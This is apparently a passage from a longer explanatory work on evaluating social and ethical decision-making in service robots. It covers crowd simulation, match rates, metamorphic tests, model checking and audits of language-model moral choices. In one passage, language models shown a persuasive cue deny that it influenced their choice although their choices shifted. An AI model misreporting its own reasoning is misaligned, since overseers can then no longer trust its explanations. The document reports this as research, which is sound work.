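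Testing only with such cooperative pedestrians can make a bad robot look good. In *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021) tested two deliberately crude programs in simulated crowds. One drove straight toward its goal and stopped only when someone was within 20 centimeters. The other used no sensors at all. Among ORCA pedestrians, both reached the goal faster than a robot that used ORCA. Among social-force pedestrians, the first program failed to reach its goal once there was more than one person per five square meters, and the program without sensors collided in over 70% of cases.

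Simulated people can also be too uncooperative. In *SocialNav* (2025), pedestrians follow their own routes and leave all the avoiding to the robot. Real people fall somewhere between full cooperation and none, so testing both extremes at least shows how much a result depends on cooperation.

Using recordings of real pedestrians avoids having to invent rules for how people move, but a recorded person can't react to the robot. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* notes that the recorded motion stops being realistic as soon as the robot changes course. A recorded shopper would walk straight through the spot where the robot has just stopped for Mia. ETH and UCY, two of the most widely used sets of recordings, were also made without a robot, so they don't show how people behave near one.

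Learned models are meant to combine realistic motion with the ability to react. In Xia and colleagues' simulator, one learned model can plan a path that avoids other people, and another moves a body with 24 joints along it, imitating recordings of human movement. The robot's camera can then capture which way each person's body is facing, which helps the robot predict where they will go. But people simulated this way move like the people in the training data, so nobody in the simulated mall will walk like Gita unless the recordings include people who use a stick.

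A robot that trains with simulated people can also learn the quirks of the model behind them. Siebinga and Abbink (2025), in *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model*, simulated a sidewalk on which a robot and a pedestrian risk repeatedly dodging to the same side. They trained two robots by trial and error, and rewarded one of them for keeping the pedestrian's estimate of the collision risk low. That robot learned to turn away just where the pedestrian model begins to respond to its heading, so the pedestrian hardly had to step aside. A third robot, which followed a social force model, required the most effort from the pedestrian.

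All 600 test runs ended without a collision, so the three robots differed only in how much effort they required of the pedestrian. But Siebinga and Abbink stress that nobody has yet validated their pedestrian model on real people, so the robot may have learned behavior that works only on simulated pedestrians. For the same reason, a tester should use a different human model from the one the robot trained with.

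### What simulated people leave out

Simulated pedestrians rarely ask a robot for anything. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* compares eight simulated benchmarks, none of which supports communication between people and the robot. Someone testing a mall robot therefore has to script when Bob interrupts, how long he waits for an answer, and whether he then repeats himself, gives up or steps in front of the robot.

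Few models account for the robot's novelty. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe bystanders who walk up to a robot, touch it, play with it or challenge it, and expect this to fade as people get used to the machine. A simulation based on the opening week would then overstate how many people are curious a year later. HuNavSim, one of the eight benchmarks, can simulate people who are indifferent, surprised, curious, fearful or aggressive. The tester still has to decide how many of each to put in the mall, and the wrong mix could be as misleading as a uniform crowd.

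Common crowd simulators also assume that everyone follows the same rule and knows exactly where everyone else is. Mavrogiannis and colleagues suggest simulating some people as distracted by their phones and varying how willing people are to leave their path. They add that people change speed or direction when anything catches their attention. A robot guiding Alice has to cope when she turns around for a dropped toy, which no collision-avoidance rule will make her do.

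Groups change the problem more than any single trait does. *TAGA* (2025) presents a navigation method for robots near groups and reports that up to 70% of people in public spaces belong to one. Its simulator places 20 people in a circle 17 meters across, with about half of them in groups of three or four, and bases their speeds and spacing on measurements of real crowds. It runs the same test with ORCA and with social forces, and measures the share of time the robot spends inside a group's outline. A robot can score badly without touching anyone, for instance by driving between Erik and his mother.

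Even so, a parent holding a child's hand walks differently from friends in formation. Alice can't go faster than her child, and she stops when the child stops. If the simulation treats them as two independent walkers, they may pass the robot on different sides. A tester could approximate their behavior by linking the two walkers, letting the slower one set the pace and making the child stop at random.

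Simulators also need to model walking aids carefully. Kaur and colleagues list people with wheelchairs and canes among those a simulator should include, but Xia and colleagues compare eight benchmarks only on physics, bodies and graphics, not on age or disability. If a simulator draws Carla as a wider circle that can slide sideways, as most simulated pedestrians can, it will underestimate how much trouble a robot causes her in a corridor, because her wheelchair can't move that way.

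### The same robots among different people

Pedestrian burden is the delay or detour that a robot imposes on the people around it. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the least burdensome way for a robot to move depends on who those people are. The researchers took 600 synthetic personas, with traits such as patience, mobility, time pressure and trust in technology, from a public collection. A language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, chose whether each persona would continue, slow down, stop, yield, pass or take a detour in eight described encounters with a robot. It also rated factors such as how much space the persona would want and how long the persona would wait.

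Fixed formulas turned these answers into seven numbers that control a simulated walker. Among them are a preferred speed between 0.6 and 1.8 meters per second and a reaction delay between 0.15 and 1.2 seconds. The researchers then formed eight populations:

| Population | Personas |
|---|---|
| Identical walkers with median values | 1, copied |
| Everyone | 600 |
| High time pressure | 49 |
| Mobility needs | 45 |
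| Very cautious | 170 |
| Low trust in robots | 197 |
| No or moderate time pressure | 202 |
| The same people with a deadline | 202 |

Tan and colleagues tested three robot controllers, the programs that steer the robot, with each of the eight populations in the same 312 encounters, for a total of 7,488 robot runs. The encounters took place on sidewalks, at crossings, in bottlenecks and around obstacles. The reactive controller adjusted its path only when a conflict was imminent. The early-yielding controller pulled aside and waited for people to pass. The third used ORCA. Tan and colleagues also ran every encounter without a robot, and calculated each person's delay as the extra travel time when the robot was present. The worst-decile delay in the table below is the average delay for the tenth of people who lost the most time.

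| | Reactive | Early yielding | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reached its goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Collided with a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Robot's travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |
| Mean pedestrian delay | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Worst-decile delay | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

The early-yielding robot hit pedestrians at least twice as often as the others, even though it sounds the most considerate. The ORCA robot delayed people least but ran into walls or obstacles in 7.1% of runs.

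The order of the controllers depends on the population, to a degree that these averages don't show. The researchers compared the controllers two at a time in each setting and counted how often their order reversed when the people changed. Giving the same 202 personas a deadline, with nothing else changed, reversed 8.6% of rankings by robot travel time, 22.4% by mean pedestrian delay and 23.9% by worst-decile delay. The deadline reduced people's delays around the reactive and ORCA robots but increased them around the early-yielding one. Comparisons between all pairs of populations gave similar figures of 8.7%, 25.8% and 24.8%. Leaving out settings in which any robot failed to finish lowered these figures to 5.0%, 21.5% and 22.1%.

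A tester who measures only how quickly the robot gets Alice to the bathroom would therefore usually pick the same controller for crowds of commuters and browsers, but might pick a different one for each crowd if the test also counted the time other shoppers lose.

The percentages count large and small reversals equally. Two controllers tie on pedestrian delay only if their delays are within 0.02 seconds, so some reversals may be too small for anyone to notice. The order of the robot travel times is also harder to reverse, because average travel times differ by 1.3 to 5.5 seconds between controllers, while mean pedestrian delays differ by at most 0.6 seconds.

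In a separate check, the researchers shuffled the walkers' settings among the personas, so that a population's label no longer matched how its members moved. Rankings by mean delay still reversed in 19.8% of comparisons, down from 28.4% before the shuffle. This suggests that many reversals come from the robot encountering different individuals, regardless of the trait their group is supposed to share.

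The model of pedestrian movement made an even larger difference. The main experiment used ORCA pedestrians. For 12 encounters without obstacles, Tan and colleagues also tried a model in which people respond to visual signs of an approaching collision.

| Rankings reversed, by | ORCA pedestrians | Vision-based pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Robot travel time | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Mean pedestrian delay | 10.5% | 35.2% |
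| Worst-decile delay | 9.8% | 34.6% |

Pedestrian burden was the more sensitive measure in both cases, which supports the study's main conclusion. But the share of reversals more than tripled with a change that a tester might have regarded as a technical detail. Using the simplest version of the formulas that turn answers into movement also raised reversals by mean delay from 24.5% to 37.5% on a subset of encounters. Running the deadline test with a different language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, hardly changed the results.

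The study can't show how robots affect children or elderly people as such, because the researchers left demographic attributes out of both the language model's instructions and the formulas. The simulation limits the speed of personas with mobility needs but represents them as circles, without wheelchairs or sticks. Nobody walks in a group, and the robot always has the exact positions of the people near it. Tan and colleagues also had no data from real people who had both described themselves and walked past a robot. The 22.4% therefore applies only to these simulated walkers and doesn't estimate how a deadline affects real shoppers.

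### Children and older people near robots

Watching real people can reveal behavior that nobody thought to put in a model. Children in a Japanese shopping mall repeatedly blocked a robot's path, insulted it and sometimes kicked and punched it (*Why Do Children Abuse Robots?*, 2015). In the companion study *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kanda and colleagues (2015) used field observations to build a statistical model of when such abuse occurs. They combined it with a pedestrian simulation so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before it started. The robot suffered less abuse when they tested this in a real mall.

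This simulation was part of the robot's planning, not a test of it, but the same steps would also suit testing. The researchers observed children, built the model from what they saw, and then checked its predictions among real visitors. The predictions were good enough to prevent some incidents in that mall. That doesn't show that the simulated pedestrians moved like real children, or that the model would work in a hospital, where children may be ill and their parents close by.

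For a robot that serves people, moving away from children is also an ethical choice. Mia, lost and crying, might stand in the robot's way and grab it, and a robot designed to escape from obstructive children could abandon her. A tester who adds obstructive children to a simulated mall should also add lost ones, and check that the robot treats the two groups differently.

Comparable measurements of older people near robots are harder to find. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* compares 16 datasets by place, sensors, type of robot and other features, but does not list the ages of the people in them. One of the datasets contains 4,000 encounters between people and a robot, but the robot was a Roomba, a low vacuum cleaner. People may behave differently around a machine that talks to them and offers to guide them. Tan and colleagues hope for future datasets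 that record people's circumstances together with their movements near a robot. Testers could then use measured populations instead of invented ones.

Until such data exists, a mall or care home can collect a little of its own. A staff member could steer the robot by remote control among older volunteers and record how fast they walk, how close they let it come, how long they take to step aside, and whether they lean on it. Walking speed alone can change the stakes of a decision. A walk to the pharmacy that takes six minutes at 1 meter per second would take Bob ten minutes at 0.6 meters per second. If the robot had to lead him there and back, Alice would wait four minutes longer each way.

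### Matching the detail to the question

The layers a tester needs depend on what the test is supposed to find out:

| Question | What to simulate | How to represent people |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule choose? | Decision rule | Profiles and statuses |
| Does the program use the right data, even after a second interruption? | Rule and software | Scripted messages |
| Does the robot notice a child or a wheelchair? | Rule, software, body and sensors | Realistic bodies with scripted movements |
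| Whom does the robot delay on its way? | All four layers | Walkers who react, in several populations and under at least two models |

Extra detail in a simulation is useful only if it can change the result. A lifelike child matters a great deal if the program has to detect the child with a camera, but not if it reads "small child" from a file. A tester can start with the simplest version that could fail and add detail when the question requires it. Running the simpler tests first also makes later failures easier to trace. If the rule has already passed on its own and the robot picks the wrong person in the full simulation, the fault is more likely to be in the software, the sensors or the script.

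A simulator also has to be realistic in the ways that matter to the question being studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* advises researchers to validate a simulator against its intended use. Researchers can trust a simulator that predicts delays accurately to study delays, but not to determine whether Alice would accept being left.

For questions about bystanders, running a simulation with simple graphics and several pedestrian models is more informative than running one with detailed graphics and a single model. If the same controller delays people least under ORCA, under social forces and with cooperation switched off, the tester has good reason to choose it for the first trials. If the ranking of controllers changes between these conditions, the tester knows what to measure in the real mall before choosing, starting with how often people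 step aside for a robot.

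## Scoring the decisions and reading the result

To score a robot, a tester compares each decision with its expected answer and calculates the match rate, the share of scenarios in which the two agree. The match rate means little unless we know where the expected answers came from and how many different cases the tester ran.

### Where expected answers come from

Reichert and colleagues worked out their expected answers by hand. Memon and colleagues did the same, but had a second researcher repeat the task independently to guard against mistakes.

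A tester can work out such an answer by comparing the users' complete statuses once in each profile or by following the negotiation offer by offer. The two methods usually give the same result, but if the negotiation stops too early, a tester who follows it will copy the mistake into the expected answer. Reichert and colleagues don't say which method they used. If they compared complete statuses, their matches also show that the negotiation missed no agreement among those pairs.

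Expected answers can also come from someone who doesn't use the rule. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a test in which an ethicist faces the same choices as the system, and the system passes if its decisions are similar enough to the ethicist's. The tester has to decide beforehand how similar is enough, and should first check how often two ethicists agree. For a mall robot, the users are more obvious judges than an ethicist.

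### What the two tests found

Both robots matched every expected answer.

| | Self-negotiation | RobEthiChor |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | One simulated TIAGo | Two real TurtleBot 4s |
| Invented users | 10 | 10 |
| Different cases | 45 pairs, each in both roles: 90 | 45 pairs, each in two places: 90 |
| Matches | All | All, in four runs of each case |
| Pairs that reached agreement | Not reported | 35 of 45 at the airport, 33 of 45 in the hospital |
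| Time per decision | About 1 to 1.6 seconds | 0.67 seconds on average |

In RobEthiChor's test, the robots reached agreement in 140 of 180 runs at the airport (77.8%) and 132 of 180 in the hospital (73.3%). The result depended on the place for 16 pairs of test personas. One pair, Alice and Bob, reached no agreement at the airport but agreed in the hospital that Alice should go first.

The agreement rate and the match rate measure different things. The 40 airport runs that ended without agreement all count as matches, because the researchers expected no agreement in those runs. A broken program that always reported "no agreement" would have an agreement rate of zero but still match 22% of the airport answers. A program that always gave way to the other robot would reach agreement every time but often pick the wrong person.

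The agreement rate mostly reflects the invented users. If they had been more generous to each other, the same program would have had a higher rate. The scale matters too, as Memon and colleagues point out, because ranks from 1 to 5 leave little room for differences. If a user gives two conditions a 4, the conditions tie, and a tie produces no agreement. On a scale from 1 to 100, the same user might have given them 78 and 81.

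Both systems decide quickly enough for a waiting person. RobEthiChor took 0.40 to 1.07 seconds, over four to nine rounds of offers. The mall robot's times come from a separate test with randomly generated profiles.

The systems differ more when profiles become unrealistically large. With 100 dispositions, all active, RobEthiChor took 11.5 seconds on the robots and 6.25 seconds on an external computer, while self-negotiation took at most about 1.6 seconds. Reichert and colleagues report that their system is faster, but the hardware differed, and RobEthiChor's robots have to send each offer over a wireless network. These times don't measure whether the robot chose well.

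### How much 90 matches can show

RobEthiChor's 180 runs in each place cover 45 distinct cases. The program always computes the same result from the same profiles, statuses and place, so repeating a run adds no evidence about the rule. Repeats can still reveal lost messages or timing faults, and they are essential for robots that decide with a language model, which can produce different answers to the same question.

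If a tester had drawn 90 cases independently and at random from the conflicts in a real mall and found no failures, the limit of about 3/n on the failure rate would apply. More exactly, the limit p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 3.3% for 90 cases and 6.4% for 45. A robot that settles 100 conflicts a day could therefore still make about three wrong choices a day after passing 90 random cases, or six after passing 45. The tester would need about 3,000 random cases without a failure to lower the limit to one in a thousand.

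Neither test met these conditions, because the researchers made up the users by hand. Nobody knows how often people like these users visit a mall, so the calculation gives no limit on the failure rate among real visitors.

The cases weren't independent either, because the 45 pairs came from only ten users, each of whom appeared in nine pairs. Suppose one user in ten would trigger a certain fault, whoever the other person is. A random group of ten users has a 35% chance of including nobody who triggers it, in which case all 45 pairs pass. If the 45 pairs had contained 90 different people, the chance of missing the fault would be less than one in 10,000. For faults of this kind, the number of users matters more than the number of pairs, and ten random users without a failure would show only that fewer than about 26% of users trigger the fault.

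The two role assignments in the self-negotiation test also mostly repeated each other, because swapping the roles never changed the outcome.

We can use the same result to work out how a plain queue would have scored. A queue always stays with the user it is serving. If the same person should win in both roles, the queue is right in one role and wrong in the other. If the pair should reach no agreement, the default is also a queue, so the queue is right both times. It would therefore have served the expected person in at least 45 of the 90 cases without using any profiles. If a quarter of the pairs had no agreement, as in RobEthiChor's tests, it would have scored about 62%. A match rate of 100% is clearly better than that, but a rate of 70% would be only a small improvement.

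A tester can also measure how well the cases catch faults by breaking the program on purpose. For example, they could make it read 1 as the highest rank, or swap the two users' profiles, and run the 90 cases again. If all the cases still pass, the set can't detect that fault, and the original 100% score is no evidence that the program is free of it.

### When the tester and the robot use the same rule

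In both tests, the expected answers came from the same profiles that the robots used, so a match shows that the code calculates correctly, but not that the calculation reflects what a user wants.

For example, Alice gives her highest rank, 5, to having a health condition. But someone who is elderly (2), disabled (2) and anxious in crowds (3) scores 7 and goes ahead of someone with a health condition. Only Alice can say whether she wants that result, and the program would match the expected answer either way.

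Reichert and colleagues argue that they needed invented users to establish definite expected answers. This is a good reason when testing code, because real people's answers vary from day to day. But they also conclude that the robot "reliably identified the ethically preferred decision", which is true only if the decision with the higher total is preferred by definition. They suggest collecting real profiles to look for mismatches between what people state and how they experience the robot's choices.

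Asking users to approve the rule in advance doesn't solve the problem, because people can approve a rule without foreseeing its results. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that was supposed to get people out during a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, it forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one.

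The developers gave "people are safe" a value of +10. They gave "lights are on" a value of −1 because lights use electricity. The total for evacuating was positive, but people needed light to get out, so the lights were a means to their safety. Since the lights had a negative value, the principle forbade turning them on, and the house would not evacuate anyone.

Each part of this specification looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the flaw. A tester who worked out the expected answer from the rule would have written "leave the lights off", and the house would have matched it. The error shows up when the tester uses an expected answer that doesn't depend on the rule, namely that the house should always evacuate in a fire. The system's developers couldn't agree on how to repair it. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating the use of electricity as a further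 effect of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to the evacuation.

For the mall robot, the rule can be checked against users' own judgments of described cases. Suppose Alice judges 20 pairs of people, and the rule, using her ranks, gives the same answer as she does in 17 of them. The rule then matches Alice only 85% of the time, even if the program matches the rule perfectly. The three disagreements deserve more attention than the percentage. If all three involve health conditions, the rule probably doesn't capture what she meant by her top rank.

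### Checks that need no expected answer

Sometimes nobody can say which user should get the robot, but everyone can agree that a certain change shouldn't affect the decision. Metamorphic testing, a software engineering method, uses this idea to check a program by comparing two runs instead of one run and a known answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that looks for lesions in a medical image. It may be hard to say whether the program has found them all, but adding an unrelated region to the image shouldn't make it miss any it found before. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) applies the method to robots' plans when nobody knows the best plan.

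For the mall robot, a tester could use these checks:

| Change between the two runs | What should hold |
|---|---|
| Swap the users' names | The person with the same profile and status still gets the robot |
| Swap who interrupts whom | If both profiles favor one person, that person still gets the robot |
| Add a fact that no rank refers to | The decision stays the same |
| Reveal a user's conditions in a different order | The decision stays the same |
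| Give one user an additional need | That user doesn't lose the robot because of it |

The second check applies only when the profiles agree. Bob and Carla each favor themselves, so swapping the roles should change whom the robot serves.

The order of disclosure is worth testing because the published formula can stop the negotiation early. Read literally, the formula lets Alice take the robot from Bob if the robot mentions her small child first (5 against his 4), but ends the negotiation if the robot mentions her hurry first (3 against 4).

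The actual program may not have this fault. Reichert and colleagues found that roles made no difference, which is some evidence against it. If Alice and Bob were among the ten users, the fault would have produced a different winner in each role, and the researchers would have noticed. A tester can check for the fault with two runs.

An irrelevant fact can expose the same weakness. Suppose the mall's app also records whether a user has a loyalty card, and no disposition refers to it. If Bob had a card, it would count as a second condition for him, so the formula would allow Alice a second offer after her first, based on her hurry, had failed. Bob would then lose the robot because he has a loyalty card.

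When such a check fails, at least one of the two runs must be wrong, although the check doesn't show which. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing programs that learn by trial and error, notes that satisfying these relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a robot that always served the younger person would pass every check in the table but still make bad choices.

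### Who loses, and by how much

A match rate counts each decision as right or wrong but does not record who was involved. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, show how much this can hide. They simulated a robot and two people on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole, and the robot could save someone by getting in their way. Its ethical rule put people before the robot and did not distinguish between the two people.

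The researchers proved that a person never fell into the hole if the robot knew they were in danger and had a safe path to them. Although every choice the robot made followed its rule, the first person never fell in and the second fell in 72% of the time. The robot always began by driving to the far corner, which was the closest safe square to its goal. When both people then moved toward the hole, the hole lay between the robot and the second person. According to Dennis and colleagues, the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random between equally good squares.

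A tester of the mall robot should therefore run many conflicts and record how often each kind of user loses. The groups should include people with only one listed condition, people who keep an illness private, and carers such as Erik, whose mother's dementia doesn't count toward his score. A robot that considers urgency should serve people in a hurry more often, so unequal results aren't always a fault. It is most useful to compare people with similar needs. If a parent with a toddler usually keeps the robot and a carer with a confused parent usually loses it, the list of conditions probably explains the difference.

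Delay can also build up for one person over a series of decisions. Suppose four users with one condition each interrupt Erik, whose score is 0, one after another, each just as the robot returns to him. If each errand takes six minutes, Erik and his mother wait 24 minutes, even though all four decisions match the expected answers. The average delay for everyone in the mall that day might still be short, so a tester should also report the longest delay and the average for the tenth of users who waited longest, and add up each person's delays over the whole visit.

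Errors differ in how much harm they do, and the match rate doesn't measure this. Suppose two versions of the program each make five mistakes in 1,000 scenarios, so both have a match rate of 99.5%. In the first version, all five mistakes make an adult with time to spare wait. In the second, four do this, but the fifth leaves Mia, the lost five-year-old, alone in the mall.

Weighting errors by harm can separate the two programs, but the weights have to differ enough. The robot design that Dennis and colleagues started from scores an outcome as 0 if a person is safe, 4 if they are in a collision and 10 if they fall into the hole. If the tester gave an unnecessary wait a 4 and leaving Mia a 10, the first program would score 20 and the second 26, which is a small gap for such different mistakes.

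Adding up harms can also produce the problem we saw with Alice's ranks. On the scale from 0 to 10, three collisions add up to 12, so a robot that minimized the total would let one person fall into the hole to avoid bumping into three others. The experiment had only two people, so this never came up. It is safer to count the worst errors separately and require that there be none, whatever the program scores on the rest.

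### Proving that a rule holds in every case

Formal verification uses mathematics or exhaustive search to prove that a statement about a system is true in every case that a model of the system allows. The most common method, model checking, goes through every possible run of the model and returns a counterexample if one violates the statement.

Dennis and colleagues also used model checking on the robot's ethical component alone. They gave it four possible actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 situations. Across all of these, far more than a set of 90 examples could cover, the component selected an action that left a person in the hole only if every other action would have done the same.

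The result is only as good as the predictions the component receives. In earlier experiments, another team used small real robots for all three parts. The rescuer saved at least one "human" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. On the simulated grid, it always saved the first "human". Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the grid's simplicity, since the robot could reach any square in one step.

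Someone could check the mall robot's rule in the same way, for example by testing the statement "if both profiles favor the same person, that person gets the robot". A model checker applied to the published formula would soon find a counterexample, such as Alice revealing her hurry first. Memon and colleagues name formal verification of the negotiation as a next step for RobEthiChor.

Dennis and Fisher separate proofs that a program follows its ethical rules from checks that the rules are the right ones. For the checks, they used scenarios with an obvious answer. An unmanned aircraft had to make an emergency landing, and its options were an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. A model checker tested every combination of available options and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft chose the road only when it couldn't use the empty field.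 More recent work extends such checks to changing surroundings and several agents, according to a summary in *Formal Raising* (2026).

Calinescu and colleagues write their care robot's rules in a language called SLEEC, which stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Automated tools look for conflicting rules, redundant rules, and sets of rules that allow something harmful or forbid something necessary.

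One tool showed that, under the rule about finding someone on the floor, an unconscious person could never get help, because the robot was not allowed to call without the person's assent. The solution was to limit the exception to responsive people, which meant the robot also needed a way to check whether someone was responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

A second tool checks whether the robot's design obeys the rules. One violation it found arose because the robot was designed to finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. In the sequence of events the tool returned, the person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal. The robot carried on for three minutes, then took another two to obtain assent and call for help, so it missed the four-minute limit. Someone who tested only falls that happened while the robot was idle would not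 have found this problem.

Proofs of this kind can't cover the whole robot. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* considers full verification of complex systems unrealistic, partly because components such as learned image recognition don't consist of explicit rules. A proof that the robot calls for help whenever it detects a fall doesn't show how often it fails to detect one. Calinescu and colleagues suggest detailed simulation for the parts that are hard to verify, but add that researchers still need a formal way to connect such simulations to the rules. In the meantime, a tester can turn each counterexample into a scenario. For example, the simulated robot could be fetching ingredients when the person falls where its camera can't see, and the tester could time how long the robot takes to call for help.

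## Testing robots that decide with a language model

The mall robot's decision rule is written down, so a tester can read it. A designer could instead have the robot describe the scene to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and ask it whom to serve. The robot would then need no fixed list of conditions. If Erik mentioned that his mother may wander off, the model could take this into account.

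However, the tester no longer has a rule to check. The program has no explicit weighting of a small child against old age, so a second program can't calculate the expected answers. The robot may also pick Alice in one run of a scenario and Bob in the next, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero removes most of the variation. But shoppers will still describe the same need in different words, and the wording can change the decision.

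### What a test has to add

| Addition | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat each scenario | Run Alice against Bob 100 times | Close calls and rare bad choices |
| Reword it | Replace "elderly" with "aged 78" | Decisions that depend on phrasing |
| Swap the options | List Bob first, then Alice first | A bias toward whoever comes first |
| Translate it | Let Bob ask in Spanish | Different treatment by language |
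| Rerun it after each model update | Use the same scenarios and settings | Changes in behavior that nobody announced |

If a robot abandons Mia in one run out of 20, a tester who runs the scene ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 runs. Swapping the order of the options matters just as much. If a model picks the first option 70% of the time, whoever it describes, a tester who always lists Alice, a parent, first would wrongly conclude that the model favors parents.

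*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured some of these effects on 2,939 everyday disputes from an internet forum. When asked the same question again, the models gave a different judgment in 4–13% of cases. Small wording changes reversed 7.5% of judgments, which is within that range, but telling the same story from another point of view reversed 24.3%. A mall robot will often hear only one side of a conflict, so a tester should write each scenario from Alice's point of view, Bob's, and an onlooker's.

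Users may also try to persuade the robot. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups to save from death, for example young or old people. They then added a short cue, such as "It would make me really happy if you favored" one of the groups. On average, a cue shifted the choices by 15 percentage points, while rerunning the test without a cue shifted them by only 1.1. About 18% of the statistically significant shifts went against the cue. When the researchers asked the models about a sample of these opposite shifts, in 78% of cases the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice. A robot's explanation is therefore weak evidence of why it chose one user over another, and a tester should compare runs with and without a user's plea.

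These repetitions are affordable. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that its experiment of 3,000 model calls takes about an hour to reproduce and costs about $30. At that price, testing one scenario in five wordings, two option orders and four languages, with 100 runs of each version, would take 4,000 calls and cost about $40.

### An audit of 57,600 decisions

The most detailed audit of whom language models would have a robot help is *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, which Carmen Ng and Gjergji Kasneci presented in June 2026. They wrote nine scenarios in which a robot can help only one side:

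| | Many or few | Young or old | Higher or lower status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Therapy for three residents with dementia or for one | Calming an autistic child or a grandparent with dementia | Rehabilitation for a CEO or a homeless patient |
| Education | Tutoring five failing students or two | The only respirator for a student in their 20s or their 70s | The last robotics kit for a prizewinner or an ordinary student |
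| Public services | Clearing a smoky corridor for three wheelchair users or for one | Renewing benefits for an adult in their 20s or their 60s | Rebooking a celebrity or an ordinary traveler |

The audit covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Each model received the nine scenarios in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, with four kinds of prompt. The audit ran each combination 100 times, which produced 57,600 decisions (9 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 100).

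No survey had asked people in these countries the same questions, so Ng and Kasneci compared the results with people's choices in the Moral Machine about whom a self-driving car should spare. For the audit, they changed the question from "whom to spare" to "whom to help first". They kept the contrasts in number, age and status, but replaced death with losses meant to be equally bad for both sides, such as a night of distress or a failed course.

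The Moral Machine website rates each country's preferences from 0, the weakest among 117 countries, to 1, the strongest:

| Preference for | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger group | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The younger person | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| The person of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japanese participants had the weakest preference for larger groups but still spared the larger group about 69% of the time, so a zero doesn't mean indifference.

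The audit's main measure, Kendall's tau, checks whether a model's choices put the countries in the same order as the benchmark:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose a robot helps the younger person in 90 of 100 runs for Mexico, 90 for the United States, 30 for Japan and 40 for China. The four countries form six pairs. Four pairs are in the right order, Japan and China are in the wrong order, and Mexico and the United States tie, although Mexico should be higher. Tau is therefore (4 − 1) / 6 = 0.5. A perfect match gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and identical choices in every country give 0.

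### What the audit found

Overall, tau was 0.086, so the models barely followed the differences between countries. When choosing between a larger and a smaller group, they often chose the larger one in every country. The audit counted the output as identical across countries in 48.4% of the many-versus-few cells overall, and in 83.3% for GPT-4o. A cell is one model's 100 runs of one scenario, prompt and country. These counts also include any cells in which a right pair and a wrong pair cancel out.

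The models disagreed most about age. Mistral Large mostly followed the benchmark's order in 85.4% of its young-versus-old cells, compared with 37.5% for DeepSeek and 27.1% each for GPT-4o and Gemini. The favored age group also depended on the setting. In Chinese, 14 of 16 care cells strongly favored the young, while 13 of 16 public-service cells favored the old. Ng and Kasneci suggest that this may be a legitimate response to context. It could also result from ranking children first, older people second and other adults last, because the young person is a 10-year-old in the care scenario and an adult in the public-service one. The audit can't separate these explanations because it has only one scenario for each setting and contrast.

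The choice of model could reverse the effect of status on the outcome. DeepSeek favored the higher-status person in about 3% of English runs, while Gemini did so in about 90%. A hospital that changed model suppliers could unintentionally change whom its robot helps.

Ng and Kasneci also report that the models were well calibrated in about 31% of cells each for English and Spanish, but about 18% for Chinese and Japanese. To count as well calibrated, a model must follow the benchmark's order and choose the larger, younger or higher-status side at least half the time. If we count only whether the model follows the order, the gap disappears, with rates of 39% for English, 40% for Spanish, 37% for Chinese and 44% for Japanese.

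Each of the four prompts added something to the one before:

| Prompt | Tau |
|---|---|
| Scenario only | 0.05 |
| Plus the country and a request to reflect local values | 0.05 |
| Plus a request to reason step by step | −0.08 |
| Plus examples of how people in that country tend to choose | 0.32 |

Without the last prompt, the average tau would have been about 0.01. Asking for reasoning made the answers more varied, but it put the countries in the wrong order slightly more often than the right one. The examples helped most, but their wording was based on the benchmark, so the prompt contained part of the answer. Ng and Kasneci reply that the gains were too uneven to come from simple copying. GPT-4o did not improve, and in the many-versus-few scenarios the share of cells that followed the benchmark fell from 46% to 25%. That is a reasonable argument against copying, but it doesn't show that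 the models can reproduce these countries' preferences without being given them.

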